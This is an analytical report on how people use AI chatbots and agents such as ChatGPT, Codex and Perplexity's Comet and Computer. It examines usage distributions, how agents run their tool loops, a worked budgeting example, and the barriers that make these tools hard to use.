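Signals counts messages, so a heavy user who sends 100 a day affects its shares as much as 100 casual users who send one each. The Rutgers panel better shows how little many people use ChatGPT. Its members averaged about 52 conversations each over the year, or one a week.

Web browsing records suggest even lighter use. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (2026) tracks 45,386 households, of which 20.9 percent visited ChatGPT's website during a ten-month period. The visiting households had 263,008 conversations, an average of 28 each, or fewer than three a month. These records probably miss conversations in the phone app, which would make actual use higher.

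These averages overstate how much the typical user does, because a few people have very many conversations. The people who shared their histories with Roy Chowdhury and Garimella had 162 conversations on average, but the median was 60. A quarter had 15 or fewer, and a quarter had 193 or more. Part of this spread is because some people had been using ChatGPT for longer.

### What heavy users do with the same chatbot

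The most direct comparison of light and heavy users comes from Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) sampled about 12,000 people who used it between April and September 2024 and grouped them by how many days they had a conversation with it. Light users were active on 1 to 10 days and heavy users on 26 or more. This is a low threshold for heavy use, since it averages only one day a week.

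Heavy users had more conversations than casual users on the days they used Copilot, sent more messages in each conversation and wrote longer sentences. They were more likely to ask about professional and creative subjects, but the differences were modest.

| Subject | Light users' conversations | Heavy users' conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 5.1% | 8.9% |
| Creative writing | 3.5% | 6.4% |
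| Professional writing | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Entertainment | 4.8% | 4.1% |
| Travel | 3.2% | 1.2% |
| Shopping | 1.7% | 0.9% |

Heavy users were more than twice as likely as casual users to ask for help with professional writing, but only about one in forty of heavy users' conversations were about it. The two groups in this sample differed more in how much they used the chatbot than in what they asked about.

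Heavy users also seemed to get better results. A language model labeled each conversation by whether its main task had been completed, and heavy users' completion rate was 19 percentage points higher than light users' for summaries, 8 points higher for analysis and 4 points higher for looking up simple facts. This evidence is weaker, because two people who checked the same conversations agreed with each other on only 62 percent of them. When Hicke and Tomlinson looked at a second set of chatbot conversations, they found that in those the model had marked incomplete, the person often had no real task and had typed only "Hi", for example. They therefore treat the completion rate as a sign of how specific people's requests were. Heavy users may have been better at asking, or may have come with clearer tasks.

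All of this was in 2024, before many people used agents, so the differences may be larger today. But everyone in the sample used the same chatbot, so the results show that people can differ considerably even with much the same tool.

### Seven times as much reasoning

In *Ending the Capability Overhang*, OpenAI tried to measure the gap among ChatGPT users by counting reasoning tokens. It included only Plus subscribers, so that everyone had access to the same models and tools. OpenAI reports that a subscriber at the 95th percentile used seven times as many reasoning tokens in total as the median subscriber, and almost three times as many per message.

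If both ratios describe the same people, the heavy user sends about 2.3 times as many messages (seven divided by three). But OpenAI may have ranked subscribers twice, once by total reasoning and once by reasoning per message, and then different people would be at the 95th percentile each time. An example with three invented users shows the problem.

| User | Messages | Reasoning tokens per message | Total |
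|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 300 | 3,000 |
| B | 20 | 200 | 4,000 |
| C | 30 | 100 | 3,000 |

The person who sends the most messages sends 1.5 times the median number, and the highest amount of reasoning per message is also 1.5 times its median. Multiplying these ratios gives 2.25, but the highest total reasoning is only 1.33 times the median, because the person who sends the most messages asks for the least reasoning in each.

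A standard statistical model gives a range for the real number. Suppose that messages per user and reasoning per message both follow a lognormal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. This is common for quantities that a few people have a lot of. If *m* is the 95th-to-median ratio for messages and *c* is the correlation between the two logarithms, then

(ln 7)² = (ln *m*)² + (ln 3)² + 2*c*(ln *m*)(ln 3)

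If the Plus subscribers who send the most messages also use the most reasoning in each, heavy subscribers send 2.3 times as many messages as typical ones. If the two are unrelated, they send about five times as many. The true figure is probably somewhere in between, and heavy subscribers probably also get more reasoning in each reply.

The same model can fill in the rest of the distribution.

| Position among Plus subscribers | Reasoning, compared with the median |
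|---|---|
| 50th percentile | 1 |
| 75th percentile | 2.2 |
| 90th percentile | 4.6 |
| 95th percentile | 7 |
| 99th percentile | 16 |

Only the 95th-percentile figure comes from OpenAI, and the other figures depend on the assumption. Still, use probably rises gradually, without a sharp break between a small group of heavy users and everyone else.

OpenAI's figures do not support the claim in *The Problem of the 99%* (Romero, 2026) that 99.75 percent of users make "virtually negligible" use of ChatGPT. Romero reaches that number by reasoning that about 5 percent of users pay and that only the top 5 percent of those are power users. But under the lognormal model, the top 5 percent of Plus subscribers account for about a third of the group's reasoning, and the other subscribers account for the remaining two-thirds. The calculation also assumes that nobody with a free account is a heavy user.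 Romero also says the top subscribers were getting "superhuman performance out of AI agents", but OpenAI measured reasoning in ChatGPT, which is no evidence of that.

### OpenAI's own staff

OpenAI also reports that its average employee uses 15 times as much reasoning as the typical Plus subscriber, and more than five times as much per message. These figures leave out Codex, so they understate how much AI the company's engineers use.

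The comparison also exaggerates the gap because it sets the average OpenAI employee against the median Plus subscriber, and a few very heavy users can raise an average far above the median. In the lognormal model, Plus subscribers' average reasoning use is twice their median, so OpenAI's staff would average about seven or eight times as much as subscribers. About one subscriber in ninety would use at least as much as the average employee.

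OpenAI's staff are also unusual because they build the product, know what it can do and have jobs that are largely coding and data analysis. Their use shows what is possible in that kind of work, but it is a poor goal for a nurse or a shopkeeper.

### Why Pakistan and Vietnam rank so high

Countries differ less than individuals do. OpenAI compared more than 70 countries with many ChatGPT users and found that Plus subscribers in the leading countries used three times as much reasoning per person as those in the lagging ones. Pakistan, Morocco and Vietnam had the highest averages, ahead of many richer countries. Vietnam and Pakistan also ranked near the top for use of tools that carry out tasks.

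Differences between countries were largest for technical uses. In Singapore, the leading country for coding, people sent more than three times as many coding messages each as people in a typical country. For information and creative media, the leading countries were only 46 percent ahead.

Pakistan's high rank probably reflects who subscribes there more than how Pakistanis in general use AI. Twenty dollars a month is a much larger part of a typical income in Pakistan than in the United States, so subscribers there are likely to be the people who get the most out of ChatGPT, such as freelance programmers. OpenAI warns about this kind of selection in its report. Several people sharing one account would also raise the country's rank.

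The donated histories weakly support this explanation. Pakistani participants had a median of 55 conversations, slightly below the median of 60 for all four countries and well below Nigeria's 91. There is no sign in these figures that ordinary users in Pakistan use the chatbot unusually heavily, although the figures count conversations, not reasoning, and the participants were not a random sample.

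### Is reasoning a good measure of depth?

How much a model reasons depends on the model and its settings as well as on how hard the question is. In OpenAI's tests, o3 produced two to five times as many output tokens as GPT-5. A subscriber who stayed with o3 could therefore look like a much deeper user than one who switched, even if they asked the same questions. That difference could account for the whole per-message gap between heavy and typical subscribers, although there is no evidence that it does. Someone who always chooses the longest reasoning would also look like a deep user, as would someone who has to ask three times to get a usable answer.

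OpenAI calls the measure an imperfect proxy. It also reports that many users have never tried some of the more advanced tools, a finding that does not depend on how long a model reasons.

Three benchmarks for the seven-to-one ratio are web browsing in 2001, posts on Reddit's ChatGPT forum (*Three Years of r/ChatGPT*, 2026), and the donated ChatGPT histories.

| Activity | Median person | Heavier user | Ratio |
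|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, Plus subscribers | – | 95th percentile | 7 |
| Hours browsing the web each week, 2001 | 5 | 20–25 (around 95th percentile) | 4–5 |
| Posts on the ChatGPT forum | 1 | 3 (95th percentile) | 3 |
| Conversations in donated ChatGPT histories | 60 | 193 (75th percentile) | 3.2 |

The ratio of seven to one is higher than the ratios for browsing and forum posts. But the forum data include only people who posted at least once, which keeps that ratio low, and the browsing sample was small. The donated histories also vary more than OpenAI's figures would suggest. Their 75th percentile was more than three times the median, whereas the lognormal model puts the same ratio at 2.2 for reasoning among Plus subscribers. Seven to one is therefore a wide gap, but not extraordinary for something people can use as much or as little as they like.

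The gap across all ChatGPT users is probably wider than the one OpenAI measured. OpenAI compared only Plus users, which made the comparison fairer but left out much of the lightest and heaviest use. Most people are on the free plan and use it lightly, while the heaviest users have moved to Pro or do much of their work in Codex.

OpenAI has an indirect commercial interest in heavier use. A Plus subscriber pays $20 a month however much reasoning they use, and each additional token costs OpenAI money, but the company gains when subscribers outgrow the plan and upgrade, or when organizations buy accounts. Much of the report also promotes OpenAI for Countries, a program that offers governments training, school accounts and other partnerships as ways to close the gap. These interests are a reason to be skeptical when OpenAI treats a difference in use as a problem to fix, though they don't make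 the ratios wrong. A subscriber who uses a seventh as much reasoning as the heaviest users may be missing out, or may have asked everything they wanted to know.

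## How does handing work to an agent differ from asking a chatbot?

With a chatbot, the person finds documents, copies text into the chat, tries out the advice and describes what went wrong. An agent does most of this itself, and the person sets a goal, gives it access and checks the result. In June 2026, fewer than 1 percent of people active on an individual ChatGPT or Codex account used Codex, but Codex produced about a sixth of the group's output tokens.

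### The working loop

A language model only produces text, so it needs another program to act on what it writes. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how OpenAI's agent does this. The program sends the model the person's request and a list of tools, such as one that runs commands on the computer. The model replies with either a message for the person or a request to use a tool, for example to list the files in a folder. If the reply is a tool request, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text so far and sends everything back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model writes a final message and the person gets control back.

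This repetition also lets an agent correct itself. When a command fails, the error message becomes part of the text the model reads next, so the model can try something else. With a chatbot that has no tools, the person has to run the command, copy the error and paste it back. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* divides the same loop into gathering context, taking action and verifying the results. The person can interrupt at any point to correct the agent or add information.

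The text grows with every step, and a model can read only a limited amount at once. When the text gets too long, Codex and Claude Code replace it with a summary. Anthropic warns that instructions from early in a conversation can get lost this way, and recommends putting lasting rules in a separate file.

Chatbots and agents overlap, because ChatGPT can also browse the web and run code. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ChatGPT and the agent Codex used an outside tool in the week before 11 June 2026. ChatGPT used one in 21.9 percent of turns and Codex in 60.3 percent, where a turn is one request and everything the software does before replying. Much of ChatGPT's tool use is probably web search, which fetches information but changes nothing. About two-fifths of Codex turns used no tool, so people sometimes use an agent as a chatbot.

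### A year of bank statements

Suppose a couple wants to turn last year's bank statements into a monthly budget. Their checking account and credit card produced 24 statements with about 900 payments. The table compares an agent with a chatbot that can only talk.

| Step | Person using a chatbot | Agent | Person using the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Asks how to make a budget | Receives the request | Asks for a budget spreadsheet made from the statements in a folder |
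| Reading | Opens each statement and copies out the payments | Opens all 24 files | Downloads the statements and gives access to the folder |
| Planning | Chooses among the categories the chatbot suggests | Proposes categories and a layout | Approves or changes the plan |
| Running a tool | Sorts the payments and types in formulas | Writes and runs a small program that extracts and sorts the payments | Gives permission if asked |
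| Inspecting | Notices that a total looks wrong | Compares its totals with the balances on the statements | Nothing |
| Correcting | Describes the problem and tries the suggested fix | Finds the missing payments and runs the program again | Answers questions, such as what a payment to "J. Miller" was for |
| Review | Has already seen most of the payments | Returns the spreadsheet and a list of doubtful items | Checks work they did not watch being done |

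Many real chatbots fall between these two. ChatGPT can analyze uploaded statements, which removes most of the copying, but the couple would still have to upload the files, save the result and repeat the process when new statements arrived.

The agent can inspect its own work here because bank statements contain a built-in test:

closing balance = opening balance + money in − money out

If the account started March with $2,140, took in $4,200 and paid out $3,950, it should have ended the month with $2,390. If the agent's list of payments gives $2,433 instead, the agent has missed $43 of spending and can go back to look for it, perhaps in a line that ran over two pages.

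But the test only shows that the amounts are complete, not whether J. Miller is a landlord or a friend. Counting the credit card twice would be a larger mistake. If the couple spends $1,500 a month on the card and pays the bill from the checking account, an agent that treats both the purchases and the bill as spending will overstate their annual spending by $18,000. The balances on both accounts would still be correct. Someone who knows roughly what they spend would notice at once, but someone who asked for a budget because they had no idea might not.

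OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) advises people to start with a task they already know well, which makes such mistakes easier to spot. The post announced ChatGPT Work, an agent for people who don't write software. The agent can use files and programs on the user's computer. Its desktop version has been available on every plan, including the free one, since July 2026.

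Giving an agent access also creates risks that a conversation does not. Claude Code saves a copy of each file before editing it, so a person can undo a bad edit, but these copies can't reverse changes to outside systems. In manual mode, Claude Code asks before editing files or running commands. In automatic mode, a second program reviews most actions and blocks risky ones, so the person doesn't have to approve each step.

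An Axios reporter whose only coding knowledge is early-2000s HTML was wary of giving agents access to files, a browser and apps. In *AI agents are here for real this time*, the reporter describes using Codex and Claude Code for a month to fill out expense reports, sort email, book hair appointments and report stolen packages. A chatbot could have done little more than explain how to do these ordinary chores or draft the text.

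### Why agents took hold first in software

Most of the information an agent needs to work on a program is already in the program's files. But a couple planning a wedding keep much of that information in their heads, such as which relatives don't get along. They would have to write it down before an agent could use it.

Software also has tests, which are short programs that check whether another program does what it should. Anthropic's example is asking Claude Code to fix failing tests. The agent might run the tests, read the errors, search for the relevant files, read them, edit them and run the tests again. The agent can see from the last run whether the repair worked, without a person having to look. Tests can miss errors too, but they cover much more of a program than the balance test covers of a budget. Anthropic's *Getting started with loops* says more generally that agents can verify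 their own work more easily when the checks are quantitative.

Johnston and colleagues add that software work is digital and divides into many smaller tasks. A less fundamental reason for programmers' head start is that the first version of Codex, in April 2025, worked only through typed commands, which are unfamiliar to most people who don't program.

Other kinds of work suit agents to different degrees. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), which studies 177,000 tools built for agents, notes that people use agents that take actions mainly for computer-based tasks. Bookkeeping is similar to software in how well it suits agents, because its records are digital and its totals must agree. A condolence letter is less suitable because, although it is easy to produce on a computer, no test can show that its tone is right.

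### Under 1 percent of users, a sixth of the tokens

Johnston and colleagues compared three groups: people with individual plans, people whose employers provide their accounts, and OpenAI staff. The figures cover everyone who used ChatGPT or Codex in the 28 days to 11 June 2026.

| Group | Share who used Codex | Codex's share of output tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Individual accounts | Under 1% | 16.5% |
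| Organizational accounts | 17.3% | 63.3% |
| OpenAI staff | Nearly all | 99.8% |

These figures show how much more intensively people use Codex than ChatGPT. Let *u* be the share of people who use Codex and *s* the share of tokens that come from it. If nearly everyone in the group also uses ChatGPT, then

(tokens per Codex user in Codex) ÷ (tokens per user in ChatGPT) = (*s* ÷ *u*) ÷ (1 − *s*)

For individual accounts, setting *u* at 1 percent gives

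(0.165 ÷ 0.01) ÷ 0.835 ≈ 20

If *u* were 1 percent, the average Codex user would produce about 20 times as many tokens in Codex as the average person produces in ChatGPT. The real ratio is higher because *u* is below 1 percent. At 0.6 percent, it would be about 33. For organizational accounts, the same formula gives about 10, or 8 if none of the Codex users also used ChatGPT. The lower ratio would make sense if the keenest people adopt an agent first and later adopters use it less.

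An agent produces tokens every time it plans, calls a tool or retries a failed step, so a ratio of 20 does not mean that Codex does 20 times as much useful work. For the household budget, a chatbot might write a page of advice while an agent writes a program, several corrections and a report, but either way the couple ends up with one budget.

The ratio also compares averages, so it may not describe typical users. If a tenth of Codex users produced 70 percent of its tokens, for example, the other nine-tenths would average only about seven times as many tokens as the average person produces in ChatGPT.

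All six authors worked for OpenAI as employees or paid contractors, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says 98% of its employees now use Codex agents*, points out that every figure comes from the company. This matters most for the claims that make Codex look impressive. The finding that fewer than 1 percent of individual users use Codex is more credible, because OpenAI had little reason to understate that number.

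Household use was rarer still. A language model classified people by their main type of use, based on their recent requests. About 1 percent of individual Codex users mainly used it for personal finance and 0.7 percent for household administration, while nearly 60 percent were software developers of some kind. Given the share of people who used Codex at all, fewer than one in 10,000 active individual users were mainly using it for their own finances. More must have asked it for a budget at some point, since a programmer who did so once would still be classified as a programmer. The figures also exclude users of ChatGPT Work, an agent OpenAI added a month later.

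### What intensive users do

A person who gives an agent a 20-minute job can start a second agent while waiting. Johnston and colleagues counted how many Codex tasks each person ran at once during one week, ignoring overlaps of 30 seconds or less. About 64 percent of individual users and 67 percent of organizational users never ran two at once. Among OpenAI's staff, 11 percent never did, and 29 percent ran five or more at once at some point.

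Heavy users also save instructions for reuse. A "skill" in Codex is a folder of written instructions for a kind of task, sometimes with programs or reference files. The couple could use one to record how they sort their payments, and then run it every month. The share of weekly Codex users who used at least one skill rose from 5.4 percent on 1 March 2026 to 26.6 percent on 11 June. These figures include skills that OpenAI preinstalls, such as image generation, but much of the growth came from plugins, which connect Codex to services such as Google Drive, and from skills that people or organizations had made themselves.

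Run times vary widely even inside OpenAI. On 11 June, Codex worked for a total of 2.5 hours for the median employee. At the 99th percentile, it worked for about 71 hours a day, an average of about three agents running at once around the clock. Outside OpenAI, total run times were much lower, and the typical person used Codex only occasionally.

People also began to ask for help with longer tasks. Johnston and colleagues took a random 0.1 percent sample of individual users who let OpenAI train on their data. They had a language model read these users' requests and estimate how long an experienced person would need to do each task without AI.

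| Longest request in the month | December 2025 | May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| At least one hour of human work | 35.4% of users | 70.2% of users |
| At least eight hours of human work | 2.1% of users | 25.6% of users |

These shares count people who made at least one such request, so they would rise even if people only sent more requests of the same kind. If each request has the same chance *p* of being a long one, the share of people who send at least one among *n* requests is

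1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If *p* stayed the same, people would have had to send about 14 times as many requests in May as in December to produce the rise in eight-hour tasks, but less than three times as many to produce the rise in one-hour tasks. A single increase in volume can't explain both, so very long tasks probably also became a larger share of requests. But the number of Codex users grew more than fivefold between January and June, so the table does not show that the same people learned to hand over bigger jobs.

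The time estimates are also uncertain. When Johnston and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 programming puzzles, its estimates correlated at 0.65 with the average time of the five fastest human solvers. The method can therefore distinguish easy puzzles from hard ones, but short, self-contained puzzles are a weak test of whether it can identify a day's work in an office. It also estimates the size of the requested job without measuring whether Codex finished it, so someone who asked for a complete accounting program and got one that didn't work would still count as having delegated more than eight hours of work.

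Many people with access to an agent still use it lightly. According to Axios, 80.6 percent of the sampled users made at least one request that would take a person more than 30 minutes, so about a fifth made none. Running one task at a time is weaker evidence of light use, since that task could be long. But together with the modest run times outside OpenAI, it suggests that the typical Codex user gives it an occasional job rather than managing a team of agents.

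### Agents outside programming

The best evidence on agents for general use comes from Perplexity, a company that sells an AI search engine. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) studied Comet, Perplexity's web browser with a built-in agent, between July and October 2025. It counted a request as agentic only if the software took control of the browser or acted in another application, such as email, so a web search alone did not count.

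Personal matters made up 55 percent of agentic requests, professional work 30 percent and education 16 percent. The study left out company accounts, which lowers the professional share. By topic, productivity (including documents, email and account settings) accounted for 36 percent, learning and research for 21 percent, media for 16 percent and shopping for 10 percent. People in digital technology jobs made up 26 percent of Comet browser users and 28 percent of those who tried the agent, so they were barely more likely than the average Comet user to try it.

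This is very different from Codex, and it suggests that people will use agents for ordinary purposes when the agent is built into a familiar program. But many of these requests were small. The most common tasks were helping with course exercises, summarizing research, editing documents and searching for products, much of which a chatbot can also do. Filtering a page of shoes by price, for example, counts as agentic if the software clicks the buttons, even though it saves the person only a few seconds.

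The study also reports that the first people to get Comet made nine times as many agentic requests each as those who joined when it opened to everyone. The first group were subscribers to a $200-a-month plan and people selected from a waiting list, who were probably keen already. They also had 15 weeks to use it, while the last group had three, so per week they made less than twice as many requests each. Early adopters were more likely to try the agent, but among people who used it at all, their weekly rate was no higher.

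A second study, *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work* (Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues, 2026), compared an agent with a chatbot on the same tasks. It used 10,000 pairs of nearly identical first messages from February to May 2026. In each pair, the same person sent one message to Perplexity's Search, which answers questions, and the other to Computer, its general-purpose agent. The table combines the study's results with further details from an article of the same name by Yang.

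| Measure | Search | Computer |
|---|---|---|
| Average time the software worked by itself, per session | 33 seconds | 26 minutes |
| Sessions that paused to ask the person something | 0.8% | 38% |
| Sessions the person stopped | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| Sessions that used a connected outside service | 1.8% | 7.9% |
| Estimated time to finish the task | 269 minutes | 36 minutes |

Computer paused mostly to get approval or ask a clarifying question. People rarely stopped a session, which Yang takes as a sign that they largely trust the agent to finish. They may also have been doing something else and not noticed a reason to stop it.

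People who adopted Computer went on to use Search more than similar people who had not. Yang attributes this to the agent freeing up time for small questions, which take less effort to ask a chatbot. However short a job is, someone must describe it to the agent and check the result, so if the couple only wants to know what a bank charge means, asking a chatbot is quicker. An agent's advantage grows with the number of steps it takes over, so people who rarely have long tasks have less reason to use one.

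The reported 36 minutes combines the agent's 26 minutes of work with an assumed 10 minutes for a person using Computer to give instructions and check the work. The researchers also estimated how long each step would take by hand rather than timing people. According to Yang, the agent would still finish sooner if supervision took up to 24 times as long. The comparison covers only early users of a new product, and only tasks that people had also tried in Search.

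Yang and colleagues also found that people expressed dissatisfaction 55 percent less often with Computer than with Search, judging by their next message. If people often turned to Computer after a disappointing answer from Search, the matched pairs would include an unusual number of Search's failures, which would exaggerate the difference. People can also be satisfied with inaccurate work, as the couple whose budget counted the credit card twice might have been.

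*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) gives a less favorable account of checking. It compares people and agents on 16 realistic tasks in areas such as data analysis, writing and design. The agents were at least 88 percent faster and 90 percent cheaper than people, but their work was worse and sometimes included invented data. The human workers were 24 percent faster when they used AI for parts of their usual process, but 18 percent slower when they used it to automate the work, largely because they had to check and repair the results. Models have improved a lot since then, so the slowdown is probably smaller now and may have disappeared for many tasks.

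How much time an agent saves still depends on how closely the person feels they must check its work. Checking all 900 payments at five seconds each would take the couple 75 minutes, possibly longer than making a rough budget with a chatbot's help. Checking just the 30 largest payments and the monthly totals would take only a few minutes and would probably catch the double-counted credit card.

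## What makes these tools hard to use?

Wording requests used to be the best-known difficulty with AI, but newer models have made it much easier. Most of the remaining difficulties come before and after the request. Users have to think of a job to hand over, give the AI the facts and access it needs, and check what comes back. They don't always notice these difficulties. In one test, people using AI agents for the first time rated them fairly easy to use, although nearly half had run into a technical failure.

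*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) summarizes two gaps between people and machines that the cognitive scientist Donald Norman described in 1988. The gulf of execution is the difficulty of working out how to make a machine do what you want, and the gulf of evaluation is the difficulty of interpreting what it produces. People can type requests to a chatbot in ordinary language, which narrows the gulf of execution. But the same request can produce different answers, which may widen the gulf of evaluation.

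In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (2023), Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues add a third gap, between a person's first rough aim and a request that makes good use of the model. The person may not know what to ask for, how to ask for it, or what a good answer would look like. They drew on cognitive psychology and an analysis of three existing products, but did not test their account on users.

The couple who want a budget from their bank statements must think of asking an AI, put the request into words, choose a product and mode, supply context and permissions, check the result, and recover if something fails.

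### Thinking of a use

A word processor's menus and buttons show people what it can do, while a chatbot mostly shows them an empty box. Someone who has only asked ChatGPT for recipes may never guess it could read a year of bank statements. ChatGPT's opening screen did suggest some tasks in 2023, but Subramonyam and colleagues found them too general to plan real work around.

Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025), in *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, watched 31 people try agents for the first time. Most already used chatbots often. They used OpenAI's Operator or a rival called Manus for two tasks each, such as planning a three-day holiday or making slides, with up to 20 minutes per task. One participant expected to supply the material for the slides and was surprised when the agent did the research itself. Operator's opening screen showed a grid of example tasks, but people still learned what the agents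 could do mostly by trial and error.

Some people with fuller access never try some of the features. In January 2026, OpenAI reported that among people who used a paid ChatGPT Enterprise account in a given month, 19 percent had never used data analysis, 14 percent had never used reasoning and 12 percent had never used search. Depending on how much these groups overlap, between 19 and 45 percent of users had missed at least one of the three features, so most had tried all three.

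Some of these people may also have known about the features they never used. Some had probably just received their accounts, and others may have had no data to analyze. Undiscovered features are therefore an obstacle for a minority of Enterprise users, but they can't explain why so many of the others use AI lightly.

Newer features are less widely used. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* reports that in June 2026, only 9 percent of weekly users at typical companies used plugins, and 3 percent used skills. At companies in the top tenth for AI use, the shares were 21 and 19 percent. Part of this gap is expected because OpenAI ranked companies by output tokens per user, and plugins and skills help agents do work that produces many tokens. But even at the top companies, most people don't use these features in a given week.

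### Putting the request into words

In 2023 the usability expert Jakob Nielsen gave the name "articulation barrier" to the problem of having to express what you want in prose. Based on international literacy surveys, he estimated that about half the people in rich countries could not write well enough to get good results from the chatbots of the time. He did not test how well those people could use a chatbot.

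Planning a text can be harder than writing it. Subramonyam and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a toast for Taylor and gets something generic. A better request would explain that Taylor is a best friend who is retiring and looks forward to playing golf, and that the speech should be funny and last five minutes. Writing that request requires some of the thinking a speechwriter would do. Someone who skips this thinking has little to compare the draft with, and may accept it because they can't say what is missing.

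The classic study of bad prompts is *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2023). Ten people who were not AI experts tried to build a tutorial chatbot from GPT-3, an early language model, by writing instructions in plain English. Four were professional programmers, three were amateurs, and three had little or no programming experience. The participants tried changes haphazardly and drew general conclusions from single successes or failures. They also wrote to the model as they would to a person. Qian Yang, one of the researchers, recalls in Schmidt Sciences' *Community Perspective* that telling the model three times to be succinct worked better than telling it once, but that people were reluctant to repeat themselves because it felt impolite.

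These findings are now mostly out of date. The study was small, its model is several generations old, and designing a chatbot for other people is harder than asking one for help. A slightly later study, *Why and When LLM-Based Assistants Can Go Wrong* (2024), is closer to ordinary use because it followed 16 people who asked a chatbot for help with software. Some thought it worked like a search engine and typed in keywords. Only two broke their task into steps and got the output they wanted. Participants called the written advice on prompting unnecessary because they found it faster to keep rewording their own requests.

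More recent evidence suggests that people were right to expect wording to matter less. *GPT-5 Model Corrected GPT-4V's Chart Reading Errors, Not Prompting* (2025) found that switching to a newer model fixed chart-reading mistakes that better prompts had not. People have also changed how they write prompts. In *How To Do Things With Prompts*, Šekrst and Karlić (2026) compared 1,000 publicly shared ChatGPT prompts from 2023 with 1,000 from 2025. The largest change, of 14.9 percentage points, was a shift from stating the requested action to leaving the model to infer it. They take this as a sign that people have learned how much the model can work out. But the prompts may come from different people, and the comparison doesn't show whether the less explicit ones got good answers.

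A vague request can waste more time with an agent than with a chatbot, because a bad chatbot answer takes a few seconds to read and correct, while an agent may work for minutes on the wrong thing. Shome and colleagues call the hesitation this caused "prompt gambling". Some participants packed every detail into their first message. Others gave only the first step because they believed they had to take an agent through a task one step at a time, and then felt trapped when it treated that step as the whole job.

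### When the model knows the answer and the person doesn't get it

Even a clearly written message fails if it leaves out the facts that matter. The strongest evidence comes from a randomized experiment at the University of Oxford, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of patients from ten scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and choose one of five courses of action, from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three AI models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

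| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right action |
|---|---|---|
| The models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The people with chatbots did no better than the control group at choosing what to do, and they did worse at naming relevant conditions. The control group named a relevant condition in a little under half of cases, and its odds of doing so were 1.76 times those of the chatbot group.

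Communication failed in both directions. People often left out important symptoms, and 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely began with only part of the relevant information. The models still mentioned a relevant condition in roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but many people left it out of their final answer. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and people weren't good at telling which. Two participants also received opposite advice after describing nearly the same symptoms of a brain hemorrhage.

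In conversation, the models failed to identify the problem in about a quarter of the cases they could solve when given all the facts. In at least half of the rest, the model's reply included the right answer but the person's answer did not. A better-worded first message could have prevented only some of these failures. However, the participants were not ill themselves, and someone in real pain might describe it more fully or ask more questions.

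In *ChatBench*, Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025) found a similar problem outside medicine. They took 396 questions from a standard multiple-choice test of AI models and had people answer them by talking to one of two models, in 7,336 conversations. A model's accuracy when it answered by itself did not predict how accurate people would be when they used it, and the two differed significantly in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning.

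Both experiments used models that are now old. Newer tests cover only the model's side of the conversation, but they suggest that part of the problem remained in 2026. *CARE-Bench* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 on messages from patients, some of which lacked the information needed to give advice. Even with instructions that improved their performance, the models recognized only about a third of those cases. They often told the patient to seek non-urgent care when they should have asked a question. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) gave six models a simulated conversation in stages and found that their judgments of urgency stopped improving after the first checkpoint.

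These results don't show how real people would do with a 2026 model. Bean and colleagues also replaced their participants with simulated patients, which did better than the people had, so tests without people can make AI seem easier to use than it is. Repeating the Oxford experiment with a current model would show how much of the gap remains.

### Choosing a product and a mode

A person who knows what to ask must still choose which product to use. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work and Codex*, a help page from autumn 2026, describes three products in one desktop app.

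| | Chat | Work | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meant for | Questions, search, brainstorming | Research, documents, spreadsheets, reports | Software and technical work |
| Files on the computer | Only those the person uploads | Yes, in the desktop app | Yes, in the desktop app |
| History | Shared list with Work | Shared list with Chat | Separate |
| GPT-6 Astra on the $20 plan | No | Limited | Limited |

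The available models differed too. Work and Codex offered GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, while regular chats had only the GPT-5.6 versions of Sol and Luna. A subscriber who liked GPT-6 Sol in Work could switch to Chat and find it missing. Work and Codex also had a slider that set both the model and the amount of reasoning, but the command-line version of Codex did not.

All three products could plausibly help the couple with their budget. In Chat, they would have to upload the statements. Work is the best match, but on a phone it couldn't reach the folder on their laptop. Codex could probably do the job too, but its label would put off most people who don't program. If they started in the wrong place, they might reasonably conclude that ChatGPT can't open their files.

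The help page shows how many choices there are, but not how many people choose badly. The Ipsos poll from March gives a hint, since 30 percent of paid ChatGPT subscribers didn't know which plan they had. People who don't know their plan are unlikely to know which models it includes in which mode. Companies can reduce this burden by having the software choose the model.

### Supplying context and permissions

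Setting up an agent takes more work than opening a chatbot. For the budget, the couple would have to install the desktop app, open the right folder and grant access to it. Programmers have more to set up. To start a Codex job from a phone, they must first create an "environment" on a computer or the web, and those who use typed commands need version 0.153.0 or newer to see GPT-6 Astra. An employee may also need an administrator to turn the tools on, and Work in the cloud, Work on the employee's computer, and Codex each have a separate switch.

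Many tasks also require a password. Shome and colleagues found that some people did not want to give an agent access to their Google account, and others didn't understand why they had to log in. When Operator prompted people to take over its browser and sign in to Google Slides, some thought they had to make the slides themselves. One said, "I'm giving you a job, and you're throwing the job back at me."

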